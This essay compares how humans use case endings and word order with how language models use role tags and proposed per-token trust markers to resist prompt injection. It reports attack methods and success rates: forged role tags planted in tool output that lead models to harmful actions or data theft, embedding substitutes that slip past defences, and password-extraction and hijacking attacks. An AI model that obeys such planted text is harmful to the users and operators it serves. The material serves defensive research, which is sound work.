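Suppose a learner of the language in the table starts by guessing, and each mistake adds one unit of strength to every cue that was right. In the first 100 sentences, the learner makes about 50 mistakes. These add about 45 units to order, which is right nine times in ten, and about 30 to endings. From then on the learner follows order in every sentence, so it makes mistakes only in the ten sentences per hundred where order and endings conflict, and each mistake strengthens endings alone. After about 15 conflicts, or 150 more sentences, the two cues are equally strong. Soon afterwards the learner follows endings in every conflict and stops making mistakes.

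This takes longer when conflicts are rarer. If only one sentence in a thousand contained a conflict, closing the same gap would take about 15,000 sentences. If the learner never met a conflict, order would always give the right answer. The learner would then keep favoring order indefinitely and could not discover from experience that endings were the better guide.

Language model training differs in detail, because it also adjusts the model's parameters after correct predictions. But the risk is similar. Role tags and wording usually agree in the training examples, so a model can get the right answers from wording alone.

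#### When an early cue blocks a better one

Matessa and Anderson describe an experiment from 1991 in which McDonald and MacWhinney replaced the language with geometric figures. Participants saw two figures at a time and had to learn which one was "dominant". The figures' size, shading and shape took the places of the linguistic cues. The researchers varied which visual feature had which role, but one version had these percentages:

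| | Size | Shading | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall validity | 80 | 55 | 48 |
| Conflict validity | 20 | 80 | 52 |

Over the first 50 pairs, participants relied most on size. By the end of 200 pairs, they relied most on shading, as the Competition Model predicts. The cues conflicted in a quarter of the pairs, so participants had many chances to learn that size was unreliable.

They did not correct themselves fully. At the end they still used size more than shape, although shape was right much more often in conflicts. Matessa and Anderson attribute this to people trying one cue at a time. In their model, a learner estimates how reliable each cue is from the occasions when he or she actually used it:

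E = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

In this model, every cue starts at 0.5. A learner who decides by size on one trial learns about size but not about shape, so early success with one cue can keep the learner from finding out how good another is. The evidence for this model over the Competition Model is mixed. Its predictions correlated less well with participants' choices than the Competition Model's did in one experiment (0.70 against 0.81) and much better in a second (0.90 against 0.63).

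German-speaking children hear correct case marking every day, but they tend to take the first noun as the one acting, even when the article shows otherwise. Gamper (2019), in *The role of case and animacy*, reports that clear accusative and dative articles weaken this tendency, but cites studies in which it continued past the age of five and even until puberty.

### When readers override the grammar

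Adults also misunderstand sentences whose grammar is clear. In 2003 the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira reported that English speakers often misinterpreted implausible passives, such as "The angler was caught by the fish". They made more errors on these than on plausible passives or on active sentences of either kind. Luke and Ferreira co-wrote a replication that used the same sentences and found the same pattern in listeners' answers to questions.

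Implausible active sentences caused less trouble. In "The fish caught the angler", word order suggests the right answer even though meaning suggests the wrong one. In the passive version, both suggest the wrong answer, because the angler comes first and anglers catch fish. Only the verb form and the word "by" show that the fish did the catching. Ferreira and others explain the errors by "good-enough" processing. On this account, people use quick rules of thumb, such as "the first noun is the one acting", alongside a full grammatical analysis, and sometimes accept the quick answer.

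Another explanation treats the errors as reasonable guesses. Speakers make slips and listeners mishear, so a listener who hears something strange should consider whether the speaker meant something else. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi developed this "noisy-channel" account in 2013. In its simplest form it is Bayes' rule:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(meaning) × P(words | meaning)

Suppose people talk about dogs biting men 200 times as often as about men biting dogs, and one sentence in a hundred gets garbled so that the roles are reversed. If a listener hears "The dog was bitten by the man", the odds are about two to one (200 × 0.01) that the speaker meant the dog bit the man, so the listener should choose that meaning over the grammatical one. If only one sentence in a thousand gets garbled, the odds are about five to one that the speaker meant the man bit the dog, and the listener should take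 the sentence literally.

On this account, people override an ending because it might be a mistake. If an application records the source of each token accurately and nobody can tamper with the markers, the chance of a wrong marker is effectively zero, so plausibility should never outweigh the marker. But a model that learned to use markers the way people use endings would still weigh them against everything else.

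#### Misreadings in a language with case

English passives don't involve case endings, so a closer comparison needs a language such as German. Bader and Meng (2023), in *Processing noncanonical sentences*, had 60 students read unambiguous German sentences such as *Den Botschafter hat der König dabei trotz der Maske erkannt* ("The king recognised the ambassador despite the mask"). The article *den* marks the ambassador as the object, although he comes first. Either man could plausibly recognise the other, so case conflicted with word order while plausibility favoured neither reading. After each sentence, participants answered a question by choosing one of the two nouns.

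When asked who had done the action, participants were right 89% of the time after subject-first sentences and 69% after object-first ones. When asked whom the action had affected, they were right only 52% of the time after subject-first sentences, which is close to guessing, and 62% after object-first ones. German students probably don't misunderstand half of the simplest sentences in their language, and these participants were paying attention, since they answered 99% of the questions about the filler sentences correctly. The 69% score may therefore not mean that they failed to use the articles.

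Bader and Meng conclude that participants understood the sentences but had trouble retrieving the right noun from memory when asked about them. The reading times support this. Participants read sentences slightly faster when they went on to answer correctly. If they got object-first sentences wrong because they settled for a quick interpretation, they should have spent less time on the ones they got wrong.

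In *Event plausibility influences language comprehension in reversal anomalies*, Arkhipova, Vasishth and Rabovsky found evidence against a purely memory-based explanation when plausibility was involved. They recorded brain activity from 159 people reading German sentences, such as ones about which surfer a shark had attacked or which shark a surfer had attacked. The object came first in both, and the articles made the roles clear. They looked for the P600, an electrical response that usually appears when a reader has to reanalyze a sentence.

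When readers understood the implausible version correctly, it produced a larger P600 than the plausible version. The evidence for this was strong, with a Bayes factor of 24, meaning that the data were 24 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. When readers got the roles wrong, no increase appeared, though the Bayes factor of 0.34 favours the absence of an effect by only about three to one. The difference arose before readers saw any question, so a problem with answering questions can't easily explain it. Readers who made the mistake seem to have processed the sentence about the surfer attacking the shark as if the shark had attacked the surfer.

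Case endings therefore don't guarantee the right reading, even for native speakers. Readers usually follow the endings, and some apparent failures come from how researchers ask about the sentences. But readers can still misread a sentence if they expect a different event strongly enough.

### How neural networks learn case and order

Neural networks can learn roles from either markers or order, and in a 2002 study the two cues were about equally useful to simple recurrent networks. Later experiments tested what networks do with redundant markers. *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2021) trained small networks to describe routes on a grid. An instruction such as "m1 up 2 m2 left 3 m3 down 1" means two steps up, three left and one down. The markers *m1*, *m2* and *m3* show the order of the moves, so they are redundant in a language where phrases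 always appear in that order.

Over ten generations, each new network learned from the previous one, and the redundant markers survived. Unlike the human learners described earlier, the networks mostly reproduced the mix of sentences in their training data. When the researchers favoured shorter sentences, the networks began to leave out whole phrases and the information in them.

The networks performed badly when marking was unreliable. In one language, half of the sentences had free order, and each marker had a 10% chance of being missing. Lian and colleagues expected the networks either to abandon the markers or to use them more consistently. Instead, the language became unintelligible within a few generations. These were tiny networks with one layer, and errors accumulated as each network copied the one before it, so the result is weak evidence of how a large model would handle an occasional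 missing marker. It does show that a network can reproduce a marker faithfully without needing it.

Ghosh and colleagues found that removing position information from BERT did less damage in languages with many word forms. This held for working out which words depend on which, and also for recognising names (a rank correlation of −0.74) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (−0.77). The correlation was weakest for recognising paraphrases (−0.49). They measured word structure by dividing the number of different word forms in a text by its total number of words, so the measure covers much more than case.

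Trust markers would have to compete with position even if a designer removed the model's position encoding to make it rely on them. Ghosh and colleagues also cite studies from 2022 in which models of the type now used for chatbots remained competitive without any position encoding. These models process each token using only the ones before it, and this restriction alone lets them learn each token's position.

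#### Recent work on language models

*What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) suggests that case markers are fairly easy for language models to learn. It tested small models trained on artificial languages with separate markers for subject and object. Across two types of network and two training schedules, the models averaged 96% to 98% accuracy on judgments about case markers, compared with 74% to 85% on judgments about verbs. For the transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, accuracy on case barely correlated with how common a language's word order is among human languages. But a network could pass this test by learning which markers are grammatical, without having to follow a marker over a conflicting cue.

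English is an awkward language for teaching models to use such markers. *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking* (2026) added an artificial marker to the end of each qualifying noun phrase in English text. The paper cautions that English word order and agreement already reveal most roles, so English may provide weaker evidence about case than a language with flexible order would. In terms of the Competition Model, a marker that always agrees with word order never corrects a reading based on that order. Developers who added trust markers to existing conversations would face the same difficulty unless they also included examples where the marker and the wording disagree.

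Lithuanian allows a more direct test of a current model because it has case endings and lets the object come first. *Lost in Compression* (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, short passages that each contained one object-first Lithuanian sentence, and asked who had performed the action. The English versions used the usual subject-first order. With the full passages, the model answered all 75 questions correctly in both languages. In Lithuanian, it followed the case endings rather than the order of the nouns.

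The researchers then shortened the passages to about a third of their length with a tool that deletes the words it rates least important. The model still answered 74 of the 75 English questions correctly, but only 62 of the Lithuanian ones. Every wrong answer was "not stated". The model never named the person acted on, but the researchers point out that this answer was unlikely because the question mentioned that person.

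The shortening kept 89% of the Lithuanian words and 75% of the English words. One possible explanation is that the tool kept the stems of some words but lost their endings. The researchers did not check individual endings, and they describe the results as preliminary. If they are right that the shortening destroyed the cues to the roles, the problem was in the text the model received, because GPT-5.4-mini had used the same endings perfectly when they were intact.

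The Lithuanian test used sentences built from six nouns and five verbs, in which case endings conflicted with word order. It did not test endings that conflicted with a strong expectation about who would do what to whom, which is where human readers of German made mistakes.

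## What a trust marker is, and whether an attacker can write one

The writer of a Latin sentence also writes its case endings, but a trust marker has to come from a source other than the text's author, who may be the attacker. The obvious candidate is the application that assembles the model's input.

Suppose the input consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, and the application has recorded the source sᵢ of each one. A fixed table T gives every source a trust level, and the marker on token i is:

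rᵢ = T(sᵢ)

A standard model predicts the next token from t₁, …, tₙ, while a model with trust markers predicts it from the pairs (t₁, r₁), …, (tₙ, rₙ), where rᵢ is the marker on token tᵢ. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, use a table with four levels: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user's messages and 3 for outside content. If a web page contains a planted sentence about the user's password file, every token of that sentence gets a 3, like the rest of the page.

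To stop prompt injection, such a marker has to pass six tests:

1. Every token carries it.
2. It does not depend on the token's position.
3. The application sets it.
4. No text can produce it.
5. It survives through the model's layers.
6. The model acts on it.

Software outside the model can label every token and prevent an attacker's text from influencing the labels. Whether the labels survive and change the model's behaviour depends on how developers build and train the model.

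### Case endings and evidentials

Case endings only partly pass the tests of coverage and position. Verbs and conjunctions have no case, and a Warlpiri noun phrase needs only one ending as long as its words stay together. Where two cases share a form, as in the Russian sentence about the mother and the daughter, readers rely on position instead. The bigger difference is that anyone can write any ending. A Latin writer can put *Paulus Marcum videt* ("Paul sees Marcus") even when Marcus is the one who sees Paul.

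Some languages have markers that come closer. Evidentials show how the speaker knows what they are saying. *Evidentials in the Tuyuca Verb* (Barnes 1984) describes five in Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil. LibreTexts' *Some common types of evidential systems* illustrates them with the sentence "He played soccer". The suffix *-yigi* (*díiga apé-yigi*) means that the speaker heard about the game from someone else, and *-hĩyi* means that it is reasonable to assume he played. The other three suffixes are for things the speaker saw, perceived through another sense, or worked out from direct evidence. In Tariana, another Amazonian language, a main clause without an evidential is ungrammatical.

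An evidential is more like a trust marker than case is, because it marks the source of information and stays the same whether a noun is the subject or the object. But one evidential covers a whole clause, much as one role tag covers a whole web page, and the speaker still chooses it. Someone who only heard about a game from a neighbour can use the suffix for things he saw himself, and the listener can't tell from the suffix that this is false. A trust marker should be set by the system that delivers the text, not by the person who wrote it.

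*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) defines "channel-bound provenance metadata" as a tag on each segment of input that identifies where the segment came from. An attacker cannot forge the tag by writing text, and a trusted component outside the model verifies it.

### The argument for trust markers

The case for trust markers rests on four premises:

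1. The application knows where each stretch of text came from.
2. A label on every token preserves that information.
3. An attacker who writes text cannot change the labels.
4. The model carries out a request only if the request's tokens have a sufficiently trusted label.

If all four premises are true, the model does not obey injected text. Knowing the source, attaching the labels and protecting them are engineering matters. The premise about obedience is a claim about what the model learns and is much less certain.

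Zhang and colleagues point out that the application can identify the source of a stretch of text without judging its content, because the application itself took the text from the operator's settings, the user's message or a fetched document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption for its scheme, which marks data by rotating its embeddings, and limits the scheme to single exchanges in which the roles are clear. Identifying the source is harder when a user pastes a stranger's email into a message, because the application records the user as the source.

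A tokenizer may join the last letters of one source to the first letters of the next, creating a token that has two sources and so no single correct label. The application can prevent this by tokenizing each source separately. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, compared this with tokenizing the whole prompt at once, using 120 cases for each of two models. Separate tokenizing made a prompt at most one token longer, except when they deliberately split up role tags.

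In principle, the application can protect the labels simply by sending them to the model as a separate list of numbers alongside the tokens. An attacker who controls only the text of a web page cannot write to that list, just as a customer's name cannot alter a command that a database has already parsed. To change a label, the attacker would need to exploit a software bug or break into the system.

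The premise about obedience is different because a label means nothing to a model until training gives it a meaning. Zhang and colleagues make this the first of their three design problems. Training also uses a limited number of examples, while the premise covers every wording an attacker might try. Bhattarai and Vu require that no input classified as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands. An unforgeable label does not ensure this by itself, since the model might read the label correctly and still obey the text. Bhattarai and Vu therefore let the model only propose actions, and a conventional program decides which to allow.

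The premise also assumes that the label is still detectable when the model produces its output. Models repeatedly normalise their vectors, or rescale them to a standard length. Suppose a label and a token vector both have length 1 and are at right angles. After the model adds and normalises them, the label's component is about 71% as long as the whole vector. If the token vector grows to length 10 during training and the label doesn't, the figure falls to about 10%. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model learn how strongly to scale the label. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, added a label at every layer instead. This reduced the success rate of mathematically optimised attacks by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with methods that supply the label only at the input.

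### Forged role tags

Role tags fail the test because an attacker can produce them by writing text. An application usually writes a tag as a short string of characters, which the tokenizer converts into a single reserved token. The same tokenizer also processes web pages given to the model. If a page contains the same characters, the model receives the same reserved token, with nothing to show that an outsider wrote it.

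Bhattarai and Vu state a general version of the problem as a theorem: if a system decides what counts as a command only from the content of a single stream of tokens, some attacker text has a nonzero chance of passing for a command. Their proof is a short sketch that mostly restates the premise that the attacker and the classifier work with the same material. For role tags, though, the claim is literally true, because the forged tag and the real one are the same token.

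A model might obey a forged tag because of the tag's spelling or because of its reserved token. Zhan and colleagues could test these separately because the same characters can reach the model as one reserved token or as several ordinary tokens. They put forged tags around injected instructions in tool output and tested both versions on 400 cases for each of two kinds of attack. Ordinary tokens make the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, so the researchers split some unrelated words in the reserved version into more tokens to match the length.

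The table's first three columns of figures give the success rate, in percent, of attacks that aimed at a harmful action. The last two give the gap between reserved and ordinary tokens in percentage points, which Zhan and colleagues calculated before rounding.

| Model | Tags as reserved tokens | Tags as ordinary tokens | Role names in plain words | Gap, harmful action | Gap, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
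| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 | 39.3 |

On three of the four model families, attacks using the reserved token had success rates 39 to 66 points higher than attacks that spelled it out. Llama resisted attacks with a spelled-out tag better than attacks with no tag. On Qwen3-8B, the spelling alone produced most of the effect, apparently because the model reasons before it acts and can recognise a new turn from the text. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the gap for harmful actions grew from 8 points to 50. On AgentDojo, a test set of longer agent tasks, the gap was smaller, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

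Training seems to give the reserved token this authority. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and all three preferred the reserved token only after it. In that training, a reserved tag appears only where a real turn begins or ends, so it is a cue that has never been wrong. In the Competition Model, learners come to follow such cues over all others. The model also gets no training on tags written by an attacker.

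### Tags that no text can spell

The usual fix is a tokenizer option that converts special tokens in outside text into ordinary ones. It works only on tokens that the model's configuration declares special, and many configurations leave out the tokens that mark tool calls and tool output. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 of the models, the option left tool tokens unprotected. Forged tags made only of such tokens had gaps of 9 to 20 points on the four models tested. Leaving these tokens unprotected is a problem because most outside text reaches an agent as tool output.

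*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) found much the same. All 256 tokenizers it surveyed allowed forgery by default, and 56.6% still did with the option switched on. With the option on, the rate was 84.7% for models in the Qwen family and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

Their remedy is to give the reserved tokens no spelling. Each keeps its number and embedding, but the tokenizer maps no string to it. The application inserts the numbers directly where it wants real tags. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 variations on the spellings of tags. Without a defence, 27.3% of them produced a reserved token, and with the usual option 5.1% did. With nameless tokenization none can, so role tags pass the test that no text can produce them, at least as far as token numbers are concerned.

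Average accuracy on three ordinary tasks was 88.9% with the method, compared with 89.1% without it, and the difference came from random variation in one of the five models. The method also leaves the text intact, unlike filters that delete anything resembling a tag. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or edit tags quoted in a document, as a programmer might. Models scored 59.9% with the method, 8.5% with standard tokenization and 2.2% when a filter deleted the tags. Standard tokenization does badly here because a model that tries to quote a tag issues the real one, which cuts off its answer.

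#### What forgery-proof tags prevent

Making tags unforgeable stopped fewer attacks than the results on reserved tokens might suggest. When the system prompt only described the task, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with standard tokenization and 92.8% with nameless tokenization. Misspelled tags succeeded about as often, at 93.0%, and the same instruction without any tags succeeded 62.4% of the time. The success rate of forged system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, because text that would have formed a separate turn now stayed inside the user's own message.

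These figures seem to contradict the large gaps in the table. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reserved token made a difference of only 0.3 points in this test, compared with 58 in the other. This is probably because the models differed in how much they already resisted injection in the two tests. Yang and colleagues also ran the test with a sentence added to the system prompt telling the model to treat the user's message as data. Plain injections against Llama then succeeded only 4.1% of the time, but forged turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time with standard tokenization. Nameless tokenization cut that to 50.0%, a drop of 48 points. An attacker has little reason to forge anything if the model obeys plain commands, so unforgeable tags matter most for models that have other defences.

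Attackers may also be able to do without the reserved token. Zhan and colleagues kept every token in place and replaced only the embedding at each forged tag. On Llama-3.1, the embedding of the nearest ordinary word piece worked as well as the real one (98.4% success against 98.2%). On Qwen3-8B, it succeeded 78.2% of the time, the same as spelling the tag out in ordinary tokens, compared with 84.1% for the real embedding. They then let an attacker search for substitutes after a defence had removed the reserved tokens. The best substitute for each model came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack, and on three of the four models it used ordinary tokens with embeddings close to the reserved one.

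The test that no text can produce the marker must therefore apply to vectors as well as token numbers. A label on every token has an advantage here, because the application gives the label for outside content to every word the attacker chooses. The attacker would need a word whose vector, with that label, resembled a trusted one, and the designer can choose labels that make this unlikely.

#### Learned delimiters

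*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses tags, but trains them. It adds four new tokens to mark the start and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data. Training changes only the embeddings of these four tokens. It rewards the answer the model would have given without the attack and penalises the answer the attack produced.

On one standard test set, attacks succeeded 55% to 94% of the time against the four undefended models, and none succeeded with the learned delimiters. On a harder set, attacks succeeded 1.8% to 12.7% of the time with the delimiters. The position of the delimiters also mattered. In a version with a simpler training objective, Zhao and colleagues put all four delimiters at the start of the prompt, and attacks on Llama-3.1 succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the delimiters were at the boundaries.

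Learned delimiters mark only the edges of a region, so the tokens inside are still unlabelled. The evidence on whether attackers can forge these delimiters is also limited. Attacks with imitation delimiters succeeded at most 0.48% of the time, but the researchers had used the same five kinds of imitation in training. They also do not make clear whether the imitations reached the model as the learned embeddings or as ordinary text, which could make a large difference, judging by the results for reserved tokens.

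### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that training alone could never solve the problem. Their theorem applies to models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same embeddings and layers, with nothing that enforces a separation. They conclude that such models cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection.

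The argument begins with a guessing game. Someone sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to say whether it comes from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability:

P = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of vector, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of vectors. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The guesser's best strategy is to name whichever source produces the given vector more often. This strategy is wrong 50% of the time at a distance of 0 and 5% of the time at 0.9. Recognition is perfect only at a distance of exactly 1.

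Pant and colleagues compared token frequencies in public collections of system prompts with those in 50,000 user messages. The frequencies overlapped by 0.52 to 0.55, depending on the tokenizer, where 1 would mean they were identical. This overlap equals 1 − TV, so by the formula, someone who saw a single token without its context would misjudge its source at least 26% or 27% of the time. A trust marker can remove this error if it ensures that trusted and untrusted tokens never have the same vector, which makes the distance at the input 1.

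An attention head's output is a weighted average over tokens, so untrusted text affects the result unless every untrusted token has a weight of zero. A model that gave all untrusted tokens zero weight could not summarise a web page.

The last step concerns training. Pant and colleagues define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. It requires that decisions such as refusing a request or using a tool depend only on what the untrusted text means and never on how someone has encoded it. For a trusted prompt s and two untrusted texts u and u′:

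if u and u′ mean the same, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

C is the probability of each such decision. Any message can be reworded in practically endless ways, but training can include only some of them, and correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

#### Weak points in the proof

This last step doesn't support the proof's conclusion that the model fails on a rewording it has never encountered. It shows only that nobody can certify the model's behaviour on that rewording, which the model may still handle correctly. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that training cannot provide a guarantee.

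Semantic-Faithful Control is also an odd measure of safety, because a model that obeyed every planted command, however the attacker phrased it, would satisfy it perfectly. A model could violate it while ignoring all planted commands, for example by using a decoding tool on one version of a page but not on another.

Trusted and untrusted vectors certainly overlap at the input embeddings of an unmarked model, since "send" has one embedding wherever it occurs. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap at deeper layers. In support, they cite measurements on Llama 3.1, but these are of the maximum mean discrepancy rather than overlap. The discrepancy rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31. Two distributions with no overlap can have a low discrepancy if their vectors lie close together, so these figures cannot show that the distributions overlap.

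#### Exempt architectures

The theorem exempts three kinds of system. The first uses separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, with a restricted connection between them. The second has fixed attention rules that stop untrusted tokens from influencing the parts of the model that make control decisions. In the third, a program outside the model decides which tools the model may use. Later in the paper, Pant and colleagues add a fourth exemption, for models with a permanent label on each token, provided that the label stays intact through every layer and attention cannot modify it.

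They name ASIDE as an early example and say that it provides "exactly the non-forgeable, architecture-level separation our result requires". ASIDE's mark is hard to forge, because the application decides which tokens to rotate. But ASIDE rotates them only once, before the first layer. Every later layer adds something to each token's vector, and nothing in the design prevents those additions from weakening or cancelling the mark.

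Zverev and colleagues measured how well the mark lasts by training a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer of Llama 3.1. With ASIDE, the classifier was 100% accurate at the first layer and stayed more accurate in later layers than with any of the alternatives. With an older scheme, which adds a learned vector to data tokens, accuracy also began at 100% but later fell to roughly that of a model without marks. Other models showed essentially the same pattern. In tests on six models with ASIDE, none of which had any training against attacks, indirect injections still succeeded between 0.5% and 51.2% of the time, depending on the model and the test set.

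Even a permanent label might not prevent prompt injection. Pant and colleagues argue that perfect knowledge of each token's position would not protect a model, because untrusted text would still enter the computation that produces its decisions. The same is true of perfect knowledge of each token's source. Separate networks and fixed attention rules restrict how untrusted text affects that computation, and an outside program makes the decision instead of the model. A label does neither, so it relies on the model to treat untrusted text as data.

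## How position and wording compete with role tags

Role tags, which most models rely on instead of a label on each token, work more like English word order than like Latin case endings. A token's prompt role depends on where the token stands relative to the tags:

role(tᵢ) = the role named by the last tag before position i

A token's role depends on the nearest earlier tag, so a model has to find that tag and disregard all the others. A sentence moved from a web page into the user's message changes role even though its tokens stay the same, and a tag inserted halfway down the page changes the role of every token after it. A passage's wording and its distance from the start of the prompt don't determine its role, but they usually indicate the right one and may be easier for a model to learn than the tag rule.

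### Separating position from role

A system prompt usually comes first, has a system tag and reads like a policy, so any of the three could explain why a model obeys it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these explanations by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model. In each of their 1,080 scenarios, no reply could satisfy all the instructions. For example, one instruction asks for field names in camelCase and another for snake_case. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with and without a reasoning step, which made 26 configurations.

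The order of the instructions strongly affected which one the models followed. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, counting only replies that followed either. When each instruction had its own message, they followed the first one 23% to 63% of the time.

The system tag did little to make the Qwen models follow the operator. When an operator's instruction at the start of the prompt conflicted with a later instruction, Qwen 3 followed the operator's 6% to 17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 did so 12% to 42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which take the operator's text in a "developer" message, followed the operator's instruction 63% and 76% of the time.

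Laddha and colleagues isolated the tag's effect by comparing the operator's instruction in its real role with the same labelled text in a user message. When the instruction came last, the gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time in a real developer message and 54% to 63% of the time in a user message. For these models, the tag increases compliance in a way that position and wording don't explain.

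The result reversed when the instruction came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file. The real role then did worse than the user message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. One possible reason is that the chat formats also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so changing the role changed the text next to the instruction. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

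A change of language can also help a model tell two sources apart. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the conflicting instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3 points, whereas a model that relied only on role tags would not improve.

### Shortcuts in learning roles

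Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, studied how models learn such habits. They kept attacks out of the training data so that a model could not do well in the tests by recognising attacks from its training. Each training example paired a system instruction with a user message that could be either data or a request. In one, the system instruction was to classify the answer to a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response was "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality.

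The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 such examples, then tested it on attacks against a simulated password system. The attacks came from Gandalf and TensorTrust, two online games in which players try to get past a model's instructions. The table shows the percentage of attacks the model resisted.

| Model | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
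|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After training | 90 | 86 | 33 | 33 |
| With swapped examples added | 94 | 94 | 96 | 72 |

The trained model still made some surprising mistakes, such as obeying a user's request to check grammar that resembled the tasks in its training instructions. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples, the model's answers stayed largely the same. It had learned to follow certain kinds of task wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with answers that followed the new system message, produced the gains in the last row.

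The model also relied on how close text was to the start of the prompt. Its resistance fell when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the main system instruction. In a simplified password test, accuracy dropped from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after the main instruction.

The meaning of the extra sentences might have distracted the model, so the researchers tried two changes that added no meaning. They inserted empty tokens and, separately, altered only the position numbers that the model received. Both had the same effect. The farther the main instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction.

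Training on examples with extra sentences at the start also reduced this problem. But Wang and colleagues consider this approach fundamentally limited, because someone has to discover each shortcut before writing examples against it. They suspect that models take shortcuts because tags are too weak a signal. Training the tag embeddings raised resistance to TensorTrust extraction only from 33% to 35%.

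#### A gap in the position numbers

Their own remedy changes the position numbers. If the last system token has the number k, the first user token would normally have k + 1. Instead it gets:

k + 1 + d

Here d is a fixed gap, usually 256 or 512, and the numbers within each message still run in order. Fine-tuning on the original examples with this gap raised resistance to TensorTrust extraction from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Google's Gemma. The gains against hijacking were smaller (33% to 37% and 37% to 50%), and Llama did slightly worse on one of the Gandalf sets. Accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96% or 97%, versus 98% without the gap.

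This remedy strengthens a positional signal. It has some of the advantages of a trust marker, since the gap raises the position number of every user token and an attacker can't change those numbers by writing text. But a token's number still depends on its place in the prompt. After a nine-token system section and a gap of 512, the 80th user token is numbered 600, the same as the 601st token of a long system prompt. The model still has to detect the gap, much as it has to detect a tag. The experiments also had only two roles, in one fixed order, whereas an agent's prompt switches repeatedly among the user, the model and its tools.

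### Measuring which role a model assigns

When a model obeys a planted command, it may have mistaken the command for the user's, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues built role probes to find out which. These are simple classifiers that infer from a model's internal state which prompt role the model assigns to a token.

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for a probe, because users' messages have user tags and also sound like users. A probe trained on them might learn only to recognise questions. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text for each model and put every passage inside the tags of each of the five roles. The probe then learned to tell the copies apart. For a token with the internal vector h, it gives each role r the probability:

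P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

The probe learns the weights w and b, and the sum runs over all the roles. The researchers call P(user | h) the token's "Userness" and use similar names for the other roles. Because the text was the same in every copy and the researchers controlled for position, the probe could learn only what the tags did to the model's vectors.

They first applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned before each answer. The reasoning passages scored 85% for the reasoning role with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, their Userness was only 2%. The style of the reasoning moved the model's vectors in the same direction as a reasoning tag would, and a contradictory tag did not move them back.

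In a larger test, the researchers took messages that people had written in 200 real conversations and put them inside tool tags, as if they had arrived in a web page.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

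Userness fell by only 3 to 12 points in the tool tags. If the tags had determined the role, it would have fallen almost to zero.

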